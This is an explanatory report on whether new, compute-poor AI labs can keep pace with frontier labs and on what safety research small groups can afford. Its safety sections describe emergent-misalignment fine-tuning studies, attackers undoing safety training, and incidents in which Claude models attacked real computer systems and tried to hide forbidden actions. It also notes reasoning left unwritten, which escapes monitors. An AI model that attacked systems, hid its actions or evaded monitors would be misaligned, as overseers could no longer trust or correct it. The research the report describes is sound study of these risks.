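The historical examples show that a good idea can start small, but not that its inventors can stay ahead without scaling it up. The Transformer, which Google published, became so valuable partly because others trained ever larger versions of it. Most other labs in 2012 and 2017 were also doing small experiments, so a team with a few GPUs was not competing against labs that used a hundred times as much compute.

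SSI's decisions fit the weaker version of the argument. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) reported that when SSI announced its partnership with Nvidia in July 2026, Sutskever said the company had research results worth scaling up and that a big enough Nvidia computer would help.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are the best public evidence on how well labs with little compute are doing, because many come from Chinese companies with far fewer chips than the American leaders. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. He then counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score.

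| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 days | not given |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days | not given |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 95 days | not given |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 64 days | 93 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 days | 177 days |

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and Claude Fable 5.2, the leading public model, scored 368. Amazon, one of the richest companies in the world, was about three months further behind than Moonshot, so having plenty of compute doesn't guarantee a good model.

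Other measures show a similar gap on public tests. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its earlier estimate was three months, or 7 points. The difference is too small to show that the gap is widening.

A lag in months implies a rough gap in compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods triple what each operation achieves, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and the leader has 15^(*m*/12) times the effective compute of a lab *m* months behind. The tripling is an assumption, and slower progress in methods would make each gap smaller.

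| Lag | Effective gap |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 |
| 4 months | 2.5 |
| 6 months | 3.9 |
| 8 months | 6.1 |
| 10 months | 9.6 |

With a tenth of the compute and no advantage in efficiency, a lab should be about ten months behind. A lag of three or four months means that it has offset a four- to fivefold compute disadvantage, which is close to Epoch AI's guess for distillation. A lag of eight to ten months, as in the private tests, means that it has offset almost none of its disadvantage. Whether labs with less compute are catching up therefore depends a lot on which benchmarks one trusts. The true lag is probably somewhere in between, because the private tests are fewer but harder to prepare for.

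### The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before, although public scores suggest a steady lag. The geometric average of the probability that OpenAI's models give to the correct next token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. The ratio depends on how one draws the trend line, and METR puts it at roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

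If better methods caused this, leading labs may be pulling away in a way that is hard to copy, but part of the change is a recovery. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it fixed the problem around March 2026, two years of ordinary research and a lot of unused compute took effect at once. If so, the steep fall won't last, and other labs have less to fear from it.

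OpenAI's chart can't show whether a lab with a tenth of the compute can keep up, because it plots loss against dates and omits each model's training compute. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP (*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). OpenAI also measured the loss on a small set of its own code, so some of the sudden bend in the curve could be a quirk of that dataset.

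ECI shows no matching jump. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra tokens to think, so benchmark scores can rise while the loss hardly moves. Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, and on different data. Its ECI scores did begin rising faster in late 2025. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suspects that this was the boost from reasoning training, which OpenAI had gotten a year earlier. If both explanations are right, each company has had a large one-off improvement, and neither has yet shown that its research will keep accelerating.

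### Will private advances widen the gap?

All of these lags compare models that the public can use. The leaders finish their models before they release them, and OpenAI's loss chart includes an internal model that is better than GPT-6.2 Astra. A lab that distils can't start until its teacher is available. If a leader keeps a new model to itself for three months, and a follower then needs one month to collect data and two to train, the follower will be six months behind even if everything goes well. A leader can lengthen the lag without doing better research by holding back its best models or selling them only to selected customers.

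Leading labs can also use their private models for research. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could also pull ahead with reinforcement learning based directly on user feedback. A new lab with no customers lacks this feedback and can't get it by downloading an open-weight model.

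Other factors may help smaller labs keep up, however. The leaders need revenue to pay for their chips, so they can't keep their best models private for long without losing customers to each other. Their researchers also keep changing jobs. On public benchmarks, several leading open-weight models released since 2024 have been only about two to six months behind the leaders' models, despite huge growth in the leaders' spending, though open models trail by more on private tests.

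A slowdown could change this. Pachocki proposed that labs agree on common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each limit only when they can monitor their models well enough. Followers could then catch up with the public frontier while the leaders waited. But a limit on loss doesn't restrict reinforcement learning, and Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that labs would use the pause to find better training methods. A lab with less compute might match the leaders' loss during the pause, then fall behind again as soon as the pause ended.

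The gap between the leaders' private models and everyone else's will probably widen in 2027, mainly because AI systems do more of the research each year and the leaders have the best systems first. Public benchmarks may show little of the change until the leaders release their private models.

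## What have the new labs achieved so far?

Anthropic has made the most progress of the labs founded since 2021. Its Claude Fable 5.2 was the leading public model at the start of December 2026. A few others have come within months of the frontier. Several have raised billions of dollars but released either a middling model or nothing.

The table's funding and headcount figures for labs founded since 2024 come mainly from FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, which compares six new labs. The chip counts for Anthropic and xAI are Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. The lags in days are Raschka's, measured when the open weights came out. A blank cell doesn't mean zero.

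| Lab | Founded | Money raised | Known compute | Staff | Best showing at release | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | | 1 million or more H100-equivalents | | Claude Fable 5.2, the leading public model | Independent, has filed to list its shares |
| Inflection | 2022 | | | | | Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in 2024 |
| Adept | 2022 | | | | | Amazon hired its chief executive and part of its team in 2024 |
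| xAI (SpaceXAI) | 2023 | | 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents | | Grok 4, July 2025, among the best public models | Part of SpaceX |
| Mistral | 2023 | | | | | Independent, revenue of about $400 million a year |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | | 2,048 H800s for the V3 run | About 200 people credited on V3 | R1, January 2025, 130 days behind | Independent |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | | | | Kimi K3.1 Pro, autumn 2026, 64 days behind | Independent |
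| Reflection AI | March 2024 | About $4.6 billion | About 0.1 gigawatts | About 230 | Beam 1.0, October 2026, 11th of 12 open-weight models listed | Training a larger model |
| SSI | June 2024 | About $8 billion | | About 50 | No model released | Expanding its compute |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | More than $2 billion | | About 120 in March 2026 | Inkling, July 2026, 13th of about 100 models | Selling model customisation, training successors |
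| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | $1.2 billion | | 43 | No model released | Running automated experiments |

### Gaps in the record

The table probably makes new labs look more successful than they are, because it covers the famous ones. It includes only a handful of the 119 research-led AI companies that Leonis Capital counted as funded since 2024. A lab that spent $100 million on a failed idea and closed without an announcement would leave almost no trace.

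The compute column has the weakest evidence. FutureSearch found no published chip count, power capacity or list of sites for SSI, and no capacity figure for Discovery Loop. It estimated Reflection's capacity at between 0.08 and 0.12 gigawatts from rental contracts and a guess about what SpaceX charges per chip. Labs that publish their models don't necessarily explain them either. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about new models, found that Inkling's model card, which describes how the model works and what it is for, was much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs.

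Most of the newer labs are also too young to judge. Anthropic released its first public Claude model in March 2023, about two years after it started. When it was as old as Thinking Machines is now, it had not yet released a model to the public.

### SSI after 2024

SSI is two and a half years old, has about 50 employees and has raised about $160 million per employee. It has no product, as its founders planned. When they started the company, they promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" (Fortune, 2024).

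In April 2025 the investment firm Greenoaks led SSI's second funding round, which raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. SSI had shown the public nothing in the seven months since its previous valuation, which was less than a sixth as high.

Meta then tried to buy SSI. Sutskever refused, and Meta hired Daniel Gross. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) describes Gross as SSI's chief executive at the time. He left on 29 June 2025. A few days later, SSI (2025) published a message from Sutskever to staff and investors. He said he was taking over as chief executive, with Daniel Levy as president, and that SSI had the compute and the team it needed.

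On 27 July 2026, SSI announced a partnership with Nvidia, which would invest in the company and give it access to Vera Rubin systems. In a post that Dina quotes, SSI said the money would increase its compute tenfold within twelve months, and explained, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling." Neither company disclosed the sum. The commonly cited figure of $5 billion comes from Bloomberg, according to eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever's SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026).

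That makes $8 billion in total, though other outlets reported about $7 billion. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* reports that online company profiles give figures from $3 billion to $14.1 billion, and that the $14.1 billion figure is invented.

SSI has never said how many chips it had, so nobody outside the company can turn "tenfold" into a number of chips. FutureSearch's median forecast is that SSI will have a little under 0.3 gigawatts at the end of 2028. At Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year for a gigawatt, this would cost about $2.5 billion a year, so Nvidia's reported $5 billion would pay for two years. That capacity would be about a twentieth of what forecasters expected OpenAI to have by the end of 2026, although Sutskever argues that research compute is the fairer comparison.

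The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* reported the lab's switch from Google's chips. The switch will also take up some of the staff's time just as they scale up their research.

That research remains mostly secret. Sutskever has described it as a study of "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions". NVIDIA (2026) says it agreed to the partnership after getting rare access to SSI's work. No other outside assessment has been published. Nvidia's $5 billion investment is stronger evidence of the research's promise than praise, but the company had other reasons to invest. SSI will spend much of the money on Nvidia's systems, and the deal took a well-known customer away from Google.

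In August 2026 there were rumours, mostly from Gavin Baker, an investor in SSI, that the company was about to launch a model. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported his prediction of a launch within days, along with speculation that the model could update its own parameters while reading a document. That would have been a big advance, because today's language models normally keep their parameters fixed once training ends. Globes' evidence for this ability was unnamed experts and a social media post by an unnamed researcher in Toronto.

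By 25 November, SSI had released no model, product or research paper. FutureSearch had by then cut its estimate of the chance that SSI would announce anything in 2026 from 38% to 3%. It estimates a 40% chance that SSI will still have shown nothing by the end of 2028.

SSI's lack of published research is harder to explain than its lack of a product. Anthropic also had no public model for its first two years, but it published research from the start, and outsiders could see that the work was good. SSI's silence could mean that it is protecting a breakthrough or that it has found nothing. Its decision to scale up is weak evidence of a breakthrough, since Sutskever had already spent two years on small experiments and could have continued them.

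### Did large sums buy a place at the frontier?

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and two years later its Grok 4 was among the best public models. At Epoch AI's prices for data centres, the chips and buildings xAI was using by the end of 2025 would cost very roughly $20 billion. No other lab in the table that started after 2021 is known to have had anything close to that.

Staying at the frontier has been harder for the company. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) lists its Grok 4.5 among the new models of July 2026, alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Soon afterwards, FutureSearch found that Anthropic and OpenAI models held all top five places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score.

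A shortage of chips doesn't explain this, because SpaceX was renting out a lot of its capacity to Anthropic and Reflection. The rent is lucrative, but SpaceX would probably have kept more of the chips if it had known how to train the world's best model with them.

The starting date matters too. If frontier training costs have grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, as Cottier and colleagues found, a frontier run cost about $7 million when Anthropic started in early 2021 and about $40 million when Musk founded xAI. A lab starting at the end of 2026 would pay around $1 billion for one. Anthropic could learn to train large models while mistakes were cheap, and its revenue later paid for the expensive runs. No lab in the table that started after 2023 has released a model near the frontier.

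Of the new labs, only Thinking Machines and Reflection have tried to train a leading model. Raschka notes that Thinking Machines' model, Inkling, is in the same size class as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Inkling scored 41 on the Artificial Analysis index, roughly 20 points below the best models.

Thinking Machines does not claim to lead the field with its model, Inkling. It gives the weights away and earns its money from Tinker, whose customers include the hedge fund Bridgewater, according to Ghaffary (2026), in *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*. Inkling is unusual among large open models in accepting text, images and sound directly. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* describes it as the first open model of about a trillion parameters to accept all three and take up to a million tokens of input.

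However, Inkling is a poor test of what $2 billion can buy. Pretraining it took 1/45 of the compute estimated for Grok 4, a model a year older, and cost roughly $37 million, less than 2% of what the lab had raised. Even if the experiments cost several times as much, most of the money was spent on other things or not yet spent. A better test will be whatever Thinking Machines trains on the gigawatt of Nvidia systems it has been promised, if they arrive. The lab is already training more powerful successors to Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

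Reflection AI has achieved less despite spending more. In October 2025, it announced in *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* that it had raised $2 billion, assembled a team and built the software to train a frontier model. On 16 October 2026, it released Beam 1.0, which ranked 11th of the 12 open-weight models that Artificial Analysis listed, according to FutureSearch.

FutureSearch gives Beam's score as 30 on one page and 18 on another, apparently because Artificial Analysis changed its scale. Inkling's score fell from 41 to about 25 with the new scale, so Beam is probably weaker than Inkling, even though it came out three months later.

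Reflection may have had too little time with its chips. It started renting them from SpaceX on 1 July 2026, three and a half months before it released Beam, so it probably did most of the work on Beam with much less hardware. Its next model should be a better guide to what it can do with the SpaceX chips. According to FutureSearch, a technical report from November confirms that Reflection is already training a larger model. But Reflection has to make up 29 points to match the best open-weight model, and its competitors will improve in the meantime. FutureSearch gives it a 5% chance of having the top open-weight model before 2028.

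Reflection rents chips from SpaceX for $150 million a month. All the money it has raised would cover about two and a half years of rent, with nothing left for its 230 employees or the $1 billion it has agreed to spend with the cloud company Nebius. Either side can end the SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice, which limits Reflection's commitment to about $450 million at any time but also lets SpaceX take the chips back.

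Money got xAI to the frontier quickly, but it has not yet done the same for any lab that started later. Any lab that wanted to lead outright since 2023 probably needed large sums, though these were clearly not enough on their own.

### Skilled teams with fewer chips

DeepSeek and Moonshot are the best evidence that a good team can stay close behind the leaders with moderate compute. DeepSeek was about a year and a half old when it released R1, which was 130 days behind the best closed model. Thinking Machines was almost exactly the same age when it released Inkling, and Reflection was a year older when it released Beam, but both models were much further behind the frontier.

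Several things could explain the difference. DeepSeek's parent company, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, owned a large cluster of AI chips before it set up the lab, so DeepSeek didn't have to spend its first months looking for hardware and investors. R1 was also built on DeepSeek's third generation of models, while Inkling and Beam were first attempts. Finally, a lab that was 130 days behind in January 2025 had to match a reasoning method that was only months old, whereas by 2026 the leaders had trained their models with enormous amounts of reinforcement learning.

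Moonshot cut its lag from 95 days to 64, mostly by working longer on a model the team already knew well, which suggests that practice matters a lot.

Nobody has published a good figure for Moonshot's compute, though a small cluster can't train a model as large as K3.1 Pro. Moonshot very likely has far fewer chips than the American leaders, as is usually claimed, but any specific fraction, such as a tenth or a fiftieth, would be a guess.

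The close followers also learned from other labs' models. Anthropic has accused both DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs. Thinking Machines, a well-funded American lab, used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, in Inkling's final training phase, Axios reported. Inkling still ended up well behind, so distillation evidently doesn't bring every lab to the same level.

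Inflection and Adept show the financial risk of trailing the leading labs. Both companies set out to train their own large models, and they weren't short of talent, since their founders had held senior positions at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google. In 2024, within about two years of starting, each lost its leaders and much of its staff to a company with far more compute. Inflection's cofounder Mustafa Suleyman went to Microsoft to run its AI division, which later trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch.

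DeepSeek's parent company funded it, and Mistral found customers. A lab with neither a parent company to fund it nor customers must keep persuading investors that a model a few months behind the best one is worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year, even though strong open-weight models are free to download. This pattern is therefore better evidence that a new lab can train such a model than that it can build a viable business around it.

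### A different method or a narrower field

Like SSI, AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence are avoiding a direct race. AMI Labs, which the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun founded in late 2025, is betting that large language models won't lead to human-level AI, and builds systems that learn to predict how the world behaves. David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence wants AI to learn from its own experience, because he thinks human data will run out. The two labs have each raised a little over $1 billion.

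FutureSearch's median date for a frontier model is April 2031 for SSI, October 2036 for Ineffable and June 2039 for AMI. These estimates are unstable, though, and other FutureSearch pages put SSI's date in early 2029 and June 2030. FutureSearch also defines a frontier model mostly by its leaderboard rank, which suits Reflection better than a lab whose system may not produce text.

Discovery Loop, Jeff Dean's company, has the narrower goal of automating the cycle in which a researcher proposes an experiment, builds it, runs it, studies the result and tries again. Its agents are meant to run thousands of these cycles at once. It plans to begin with machine learning research and apply the results to its own systems, then move on to other fields where a computer can measure success, such as medicine and solar energy.

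This approach needs less compute than training a frontier model, at least at first, because the company can build on existing ones. FutureSearch sees the company more as a customer of the leading labs than a competitor, and its median estimate for when the company will have its own frontier model is January 2038.

The founders' reputations brought in money and people quickly. Discovery Loop received thousands of applications within a day of launching and held more than 400 interviews, mostly in a café because it had no office yet. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the $1.2 billion round, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, took part. The valuation is not public, but in August Business Insider reported talks at around $10 billion, according to *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026).

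Dean reports that by 2 December the agents had run more than 5,000 improvement loops on the company's models and infrastructure. That is about 42 a day since the launch, or roughly one per employee each day. Dean doesn't define a loop or say how many led to an improvement. The loops may have been small changes, of which only a few helped.

He also writes that the staff are "at least 10x as productive per person" as what the company has seen elsewhere, based on "various metrics" that he doesn't name. Taken literally, this means 43 people would be doing the work of 430. That would be a huge gain for a four-month-old company, but Discovery Loop would still have less research labour than Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which are trying to automate the same work. For comparison, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though that measures speed of progress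 rather than output per person. Tenfold productivity seems more plausible for writing code than for research as a whole.

Discovery Loop has shown its early results only to a small group of companies. Mirendil, which also wants to automate AI research, has published results for its coding model.

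## Which safety research can a small organisation do?

Safety research is the study of whether AI systems behave as people intend and how to keep them from causing harm. A lot of useful safety research costs less than one researcher's salary, while SSI has raised about $8 billion and has yet to publish any research. Some projects take only time to think, but others need records that only the company that trained the model has.

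### Theory and argument

A theorist might try to define a vague idea precisely, prove what a training method can guarantee, or find a flaw in someone else's safety argument. For example, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) asked in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* how circuits form during training. A circuit is a group of connected parts inside a neural network that together do one job.

The writer started from the idea that circuits compete to survive training, much as animals compete under natural selection, but came to think that this skips the harder problem of defining a circuit. The essay ends with an incomplete proposal to look for parts of a network that training selects together. It was written during a fellowship and reports no experiments, so it required little more than the author's time. The essay doesn't show whether the proposal would find anything in a real network, and someone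 eventually has to test this kind of theory on a model.

### Testing models through a paid interface

Anyone with a credit card can send questions to a company's model and study the answers. Outsiders can't see the model's parameters or training data this way, but they can test the strongest public models, and some dangerous abilities may appear only in those models. Short tests are cheap. Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $20 per million output tokens, so a thousand answers of 500 tokens each cost about $10.

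Testing agents costs far more. Each six-day project in Kirgis and colleagues' study of AI research agents had a $3,000 budget for the model alone, enough for 300 of these short tests.

The cost also tends to rise faster than the length of the task, because at each step the model processes the record of everything the agent has done so far. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model processes about 2.6 million tokens in a 50-step task and about 250 million in a 500-step task, which is nearly a hundred times as many. Real bills rise more slowly than this, because providers charge less for text the model has just processed and agents can summarise their earlier steps.

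Marking also gets more expensive as models improve, because they solve the short tests and evaluators have to move on to longer ones. Software can mark a multiple-choice answer instantly, but an expert has to read a research paper to mark it.

### Fine-tuning and examining open-weight models

Researchers can look inside an open-weight model and change it. They usually change it by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further, often on only a few thousand examples. A common method, LoRA, trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, so one GPU is enough to fine-tune a medium-sized model.

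In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models. Training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general, so a model trained only to write insecure code may start to endorse extremist politics or rule by AI. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied where the bad behaviour spreads. They paired three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), which gave twelve combinations. They then fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on bad answers from one combination at a time and tested them on all twelve.

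The bad behaviour spread more easily between subjects than between tasks. A model trained to tutor badly in one subject also tutored badly in the others, but behaved less badly when asked for a critique. Further training on good answers from almost any combination of subject and task brought the rate of bad answers close to zero. Each fine-tune took 20 to 75 minutes on one H100 or H200-class GPU. At $2.95 an hour, the H100 price in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), each run would cost between $1 and $4.

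Askin and colleagues also studied distillation, which many small labs rely on. They misaligned a teacher model and used it to train a student model on harmless prompts. The student became misaligned too, even when it wrote all the text itself and the teacher only scored its words. A lab that distils from another company's model therefore can't make its own model safe just by removing harmful text from the training data.

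*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question, recorded before any fine-tuning, could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If this holds up, developers could get some warning of misalignment before they fine-tune a model.

Examining a model can be just as cheap. For the website *Neuron Persona Library*, researchers raised and then lowered the activity of each of the 442,368 neurons in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, asking the model "Who are you?" each time. About 4% of the replies named someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus when one neuron's activity was raised.

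The experiment generated 1.9 million replies, including retries, of at most 160 tokens each. One H100 at 10% utilisation could generate them in about 14 hours, for roughly $40. Classifying them with Claude Haiku 5.5 probably cost more than the GPU. No human has checked Haiku's labels, and a neuron may behave differently with another question.

### Pretraining small models

To find out what a model would have been like if it had never read certain texts, researchers have to pretrain one without them, because fine-tuning can't show this. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* to see whether removing text about dangerous biology would make an open-weight model safer.

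The researchers used a language model to list 6,178 suspicious terms from scientific papers. Their strong filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version sent some of these documents to a small classifier, which put back the harmless ones. They then pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering.

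The filtered models scored as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects and worse on the dangerous ones. The test of dangerous subjects was multiple choice, and other models could answer almost a third of its questions from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the strongly filtered one 35%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing.

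Filtering also made the knowledge harder to put back. Attackers can usually undo safety training on an open model with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, but the filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on related text. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and none of the defences tested withstood an attacker who combined such prompts with fine-tuning.

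Each run took about 15,600 H100-hours, or five days on 128 chips. At $2.95 per H100-hour, that is $46,000. The contract for all of the project's pretraining runs came to $476,000. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

### Large-scale interpretability and reinforcement learning

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model does from its internal workings. One popular method is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's activity down into simpler features. In 2024 Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project trained more than 400 of these for the company's Gemma 2 models. The work took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3 and twice as much as one *Deep Ignorance* run. Few outside groups could have paid for that, but Google published the autoencoders for anyone to use.

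A newer approach avoids this expense by studying the model's own neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimated how many neurons in Qwen3-32B have a clear purpose, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. Roughly 90% of these sides had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

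Goodfire found similar results in models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. It has not said how much compute this took, but just holding one copy of a 3-trillion-parameter model in memory takes nearly 40 H100s, which cost about $2,800 a day.

The cost of reinforcement learning varies even more. The chips for one of Epoch AI's agent experiments cost about $8,000, while the chips for the earlier worked example, a model with 100 billion active parameters, cost almost $6 million. A small group can study how a small model learns to cheat on its tasks, but it can't afford to study how months of reinforcement learning affect a large one.

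### Work that needs a developer's own records

Outsiders usually have none of the information or model access that would help them investigate why an AI agent misbehaved. If an agent breaks into a computer it was only meant to test, for example, investigators need the full record of what it did, the exact version of the model and, ideally, the training data that led to this behaviour. They may also want to examine the model's internal activity at the moment it acted.

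Anthropic's interpretability team now does a lot of this work. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has recently put significant effort into investigating incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. The team also wants to catch bad behaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so reading written reasoning may become a weaker safeguard.

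| Kind of research | Example | Model | Compute or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory and argument | CarolusRenniusVitellius | None | The author's time |
| Tests through a paid interface | Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | Up to $3,000 of model use per project, plus GPU credits |
| Fine-tuning open-weight models | Askin and colleagues | 7 to 14 billion parameters | $1 to $4 per fine-tune |
| Pretraining small models | O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | About $46,000 per run |
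| Large-scale interpretability | Cammarata | 32 billion to trillions of parameters | Not published, about $2,800 a day to hold the largest |
| Work with a developer's records | Lindsey | Claude models | Not published |

### What $100,000 and two researchers can buy

Suppose two researchers have $100,000 to spend on compute and model use over a year, and their salaries come from elsewhere. At $2.95 an hour, the money buys about 34,000 H100-hours, enough to run nearly four H100s all year.

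Newer chips would be worse value for most of this work. EconoTimes put the H200 at $6.88 an hour and the B200 at $9.52. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but is no faster at arithmetic. A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100 but costs more than three times as much.

The researchers may well pay a different price. At $3.53, the median advertised price in mid-October, they would get only 28,000 hours. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported in late November that sellers suddenly had too much supply, though the H100 price in the EconoTimes figures still rose 2.1% in the last week of the month.

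The table uses $2.95. The pretraining rows assume 35% utilisation, except the last, which uses the chip-hours that O'Brien and colleagues measured.

| What they buy | Cost of one | Number for $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Interface test with 1,000 short answers | $10 | 10,000 |
| Six-day agent project | $3,000 | 33 |
| Fine-tune of a 7 to 14 billion parameter model, two chip-hours including tests | $6 | 17,000 |
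| Pretraining: 124 million parameters, 10 billion tokens | $18 | 5,700 |
| Pretraining: 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | $1,400 | 70 |
| Pretraining: 3 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | $12,800 | 7 |
| Pretraining: 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | $46,000 | 2 |

The budget hardly limits short interface tests, but it severely limits long agent projects. If the researchers compared two models with 16 projects each, a difference in success rates of less than about 35 percentage points could easily be chance. They would also have to find experts to mark 32 research papers.

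Fine-tuning is the best value. The researchers could use a twelve-cell grid like the one Askin and colleagues used, try it on three models and run everything five times. The 180 fine-tunes would cost about $1,100. If each fine-tuned model then answered about 5,000 test questions, grading them with a judge model that used 700 tokens per answer would add about $600, at an assumed $1 per million tokens. The whole budget would pay for 37 fine-tunes per researcher every working day, far more than they would have good questions for.

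Pretraining takes more careful planning. The researchers could train two models of the size used in *Deep Ignorance*, one with filtered data and one without, but they would have only $8,000 left, and one failed run would end the project. It might be better to train twenty models with 1 billion parameters and four with 3 billion, which would cost about $80,000 and leave $20,000 for attacking the finished models. Using two sizes would also show whether the effect of filtering grows or shrinks as models get larger.

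If each researcher earns $150,000, the group spends three times as much on pay as on compute. That ratio is roughly reversed at the billion-dollar lab in the earlier budget. A safety group of this size should therefore worry more about wasting its researchers' time than about the price of chips, unless it does a lot of pretraining or long agent tests.

### The same question from outside and inside a frontier lab

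In autumn 2026 Goodfire and Anthropic both published work on whether individual neurons in a language model have meanings that people can understand. Many researchers had given up on interpreting neurons years earlier because some seemed to respond to unrelated things. In the best-known example, one neuron in an image model fired for both cats and car bonnets. The usual explanation, superposition, was that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated ones.

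Cammarata thinks that he and others misread the evidence, and that most neurons with several functions have simply taken on related ones. One neuron, for example, first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Opinion had started to shift before his essay. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

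Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) concluded that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. In a mixture-of-experts model, switching off all but the most active 8% of the neurons in the sub-networks chosen for each token raised the loss by only 2.9%.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fired on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking tool and the other about the author of a Gospel. In both, it helped the model produce the name "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

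The 90% and 1% figures measure different things, because a neuron with several functions may still perform only one at a time. Both results suggest that neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers had thought.

However, the comparison shows little about the value of working inside a frontier lab, because the "John" neuron is in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta that fits on one GPU. A companion study, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), also used open-weight models. It found that neurons usually detect harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than a trained classifier. It also found that most of the methods it tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge appear only to hide it. This fits with *Deep Ignorance*, in which models that had never read the material were much harder to retrain.

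An outside group with a few GPUs could probably have done most of this work. Anthropic's advantage is that it can check whether the findings also hold for Claude. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) regrets that outsiders don't know whether Goodfire's methods work on the labs' private designs, but expects at least some of the methods to carry over.

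### When do findings on small models carry over to large ones?

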